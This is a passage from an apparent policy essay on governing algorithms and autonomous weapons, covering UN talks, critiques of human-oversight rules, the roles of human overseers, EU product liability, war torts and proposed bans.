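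The expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. In 2028 it is due to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate. It pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

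### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Even if a treaty required human control, people might be unable to exercise it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight. Some forbid decisions based solely on automated processing, some stress an official's discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

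Rules against relying solely on a machine are easy to satisfy with little oversight. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a policy that bars the US Department of Homeland Security from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. An officer who glances at the output and signs a form could claim to have complied. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this kind of evasion harder by holding that a German agency's credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Like Soltanzadeh's channels of impact, this test depends on what affects the outcome, regardless of who formally decides.

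Green objects to the policies he examined because the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also objects that the policies, which were supposed to protect the public, make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because an agency can protect itself and its supplier from criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision.

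His alternative has two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. This moves the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show, before anyone is harmed, that its overseers can do their job.

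A child-welfare agency, for example, would have to explain why a risk score should influence investigations and show that caseworkers notice wrong scores. The technical fault in Allegheny County happened to provide some evidence that they do, but most agencies would need to run a test.

Such a test needs many planted errors. Suppose an agency claims that its caseworkers miss fewer than one wrong score in 20. If they actually miss one in 20, they have about a 5 per cent chance of catching 59 planted errors in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), so a perfect record on 59 would be good evidence for the claim. A perfect record on ten would not, because they would have about a 60 per cent chance of achieving it. If the software is wrong in one case in 100, an agency that waited for errors to occur naturally would need about 5,900 cases to get 59 of them.

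The proposal would improve safety because it could stop an agency from using a system that nobody can oversee. It also identifies officials who must answer for approving the system. Public review shows families some respect by giving them a say in the policy before the software affects them, but this does not replace consideration of each family's case.

Institutional review also has problems. Agencies have an interest in favourable results, so someone else should design or check the tests. Reviewers need time, statistical skill and the authority to refuse, so Green's proposal still depends on capable people. The burden also falls only on the new system. If caseworkers without software miss many children in danger, a demanding review could prolong a worse arrangement. Reviewers should compare the proposed system with what the agency does now.

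Military secrecy limits what can be made public. An army could not publish the errors its air-defence software makes, because an enemy would exploit them. A parliamentary committee with access to secret material could review tests of the software instead, though the public would then have to trust the committee.

### Stating what the human is there to do

Testing oversight requires a definition of success, which many laws do not provide. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from engineering lists, of the kind Bode criticises, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into the trap when they add a human to make up for something an algorithm does badly, but overlook the new problems that arise when the two work together.

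Crootof and her colleagues identify nine roles that lawmakers might intend for the human. The requirements in the last column apply these roles to the air-defence commander.

| Role | What the human is there to do | What the commander would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch and correct errors | Independent information and time to use it |
| Resilience | Stop the system or take over when it fails | A way to halt launches, and practice without the software |
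| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | Knowledge of why the software chose a label |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of those affected | An opportunity to consider who may be on board |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Authority to refuse a launch, and a fair chance to know when to |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone has acted | Little beyond being there |
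| Friction | Slow the system down | Permission to wait |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | A post in the crew |
| Interface | Help other people deal with the system | Contact with pilots and headquarters |

Amoroso and Tamburrini's three roles correspond roughly to the corrective, accountability and dignitary roles here. The longer list helps explain how a failing rule can appear successful. A commander who approves every label fills the stand-in role perfectly, and an army could present this as evidence of correction. The roles can also conflict. Friction gives the commander time to catch a false label, but the delay may let a missile through.

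Crootof and her colleagues want lawmakers to choose the person's role deliberately and then regulate the combined human–machine system so that the person can fill it. They draw on fields such as nuclear power, where regulators have long set requirements for control rooms, training and staffing as well as for operators. The requirements would depend on the role. A rule for the corrective role could require a second sensor and a minimum time for checking. If lawmakers want someone to consider each applicant as a person, they could require an interview, though that would not help in missile defence.

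This approach keeps the human overseer but no longer assumes that one overseer can serve every purpose. The commander might correct errors while a general answers for the decision to deploy the unit. The approach's weakness is that lawmakers may have good political reasons to stay vague. States in Geneva were able to agree on "control and human judgment" partly because the phrase did not commit them to any item in the table.

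### Making someone pay without proving fault

Even good oversight will sometimes fail, and victims then need compensation. Under ordinary negligence law, they have to find someone who was careless, which can be very hard when the software learned its own rules and many people contributed to the outcome. Strict liability removes this obstacle by making a party pay regardless of fault.

#### Defective software

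EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

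The directive deals with several difficulties that AI creates for victims. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it still controls the software, for instance through updates. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and a defect seems likely, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

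Under one provision, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party also contributed to the damage. If defective software misses a tumour, a radiologist accepts its reading, and the patient is harmed, the manufacturer cannot reduce the patient's compensation by arguing that the radiologist should have noticed. This makes it harder to use the radiologist as a moral crumple zone, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

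Whether a product is "defective" can still be disputed. Software that finds 99 tumours in 100 is not necessarily defective because it missed this tumour. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. A machine's unforeseeable behaviour could therefore leave a victim without compensation, the situation that worried Matthias. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination alone, so April would have to rely on employment law.

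#### War torts

Most victims of war have no comparable claim. Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016). An autonomous weapon might seriously violate humanitarian law without anyone intending it or acting recklessly, and a court could then not convict anyone of a war crime. Crootof would hold the state that used the weapon responsible for a "war tort", just as a company can owe damages without having committed a crime. *War Torts* (2022) extends her idea to every kind of weapon, and to civilians whom a state harms in a lawful attack.

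In the airliner example, the state would pay the passengers' families without anyone first deciding whether the commander, the engineers or the officers who wrote the standing orders had enough control. In a partial precedent, the United States agreed in 1996, without admitting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down their airliner. The families had waited eight years, and the payment depended on an agreement between two governments, whereas Crootof's proposal would make payment a duty.

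War torts could also improve safety by giving states a financial reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose a state must pay $1 million for each civilian death, and its air-defence battery has a 2 per cent chance of shooting down an airliner with 150 people on board during a war. The expected cost is $3 million (0.02 × 150 × $1 million). A second sensor that cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent would reduce the expected cost by $2.85 million. A state that thought only about money would buy the sensor for $2 million but not for $4 million, so the effect depends on how highly the law values a life. A rich state might accept the payments as a cost of war.

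Compensation still leaves nobody to blame, as Amoroso and Tamburrini pointed out. Crootof intends war torts to supplement criminal law, and a state could also owe the families the explanation that strict moral answerability requires. Payment acknowledges that the passengers' deaths matter, but it comes too late to ensure that anyone considered them beforehand. The proposal also needs a court or commission that states accept. Governments that would not agree to "negotiate" rules on autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept automatic liability for using them.

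### Prohibiting uses that nobody can control

If an institution cannot show that oversight works, and compensation would not make up for the harm, the remaining option is not to use the system. ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly or have unpredictable effects, and restricting the others to targets that are "military objectives by nature".

Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military objectives by nature. A house or bridge can become one because of how an army uses it, and it can stop being one, as the site of the school in Minab did. An autonomous weapon restricted to attacking tanks and warships does not have to detect such changes. But a rule on autonomous weapons would not have protected the school, because people had put it on the target list. The restriction also would not guarantee the safety of people near a target, such as children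 in a school beside a military radar, so the weapon would still need limits on where and for how long it could operate.

Prohibiting a weapon makes it easier to hold commanders responsible for using it. Under ordinary rules, a commander can say that she could not have foreseen what the weapon would do. That does not excuse her if the weapon is illegal, because deploying it is already wrong and she knew she was deploying it. A ban on targeting people also comes closest to the respect that Sparrow demands, since machines would not select soldiers to kill.

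The argument about safety is more evenly balanced. If machines became more lawful, as Arkin hopes, a permanent ban would give up that benefit. Lawmakers could instead ban them until someone demonstrates adequate control, as in Green's scheme. Inspectors would also struggle to verify a ban, because the same drone can be remotely controlled or autonomous depending on its software.

The effect of a ban depends largely on who decides whether a use is forbidden. The December draft of the Geneva text said that states should not make or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but in practice each state reviews its own weapons. Exceptions can also weaken a ban. The AI Act forbids software that predicts solely from someone's profile or personality whether they will commit a crime. It allows software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts, so protection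 again depends on the quality of the human's assessment. MeriTalk reports that the chief AI officer at the US Department of Homeland Security may now waive even the department's list of prohibited uses if law and government-wide policy permit it.

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one through the UN General Assembly, where no single country can veto the talks. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines similarly negotiated a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1997. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Since 2025, several European countries that border Russia have decided to leave the mine ban because they think they may need mines to defend themselves.
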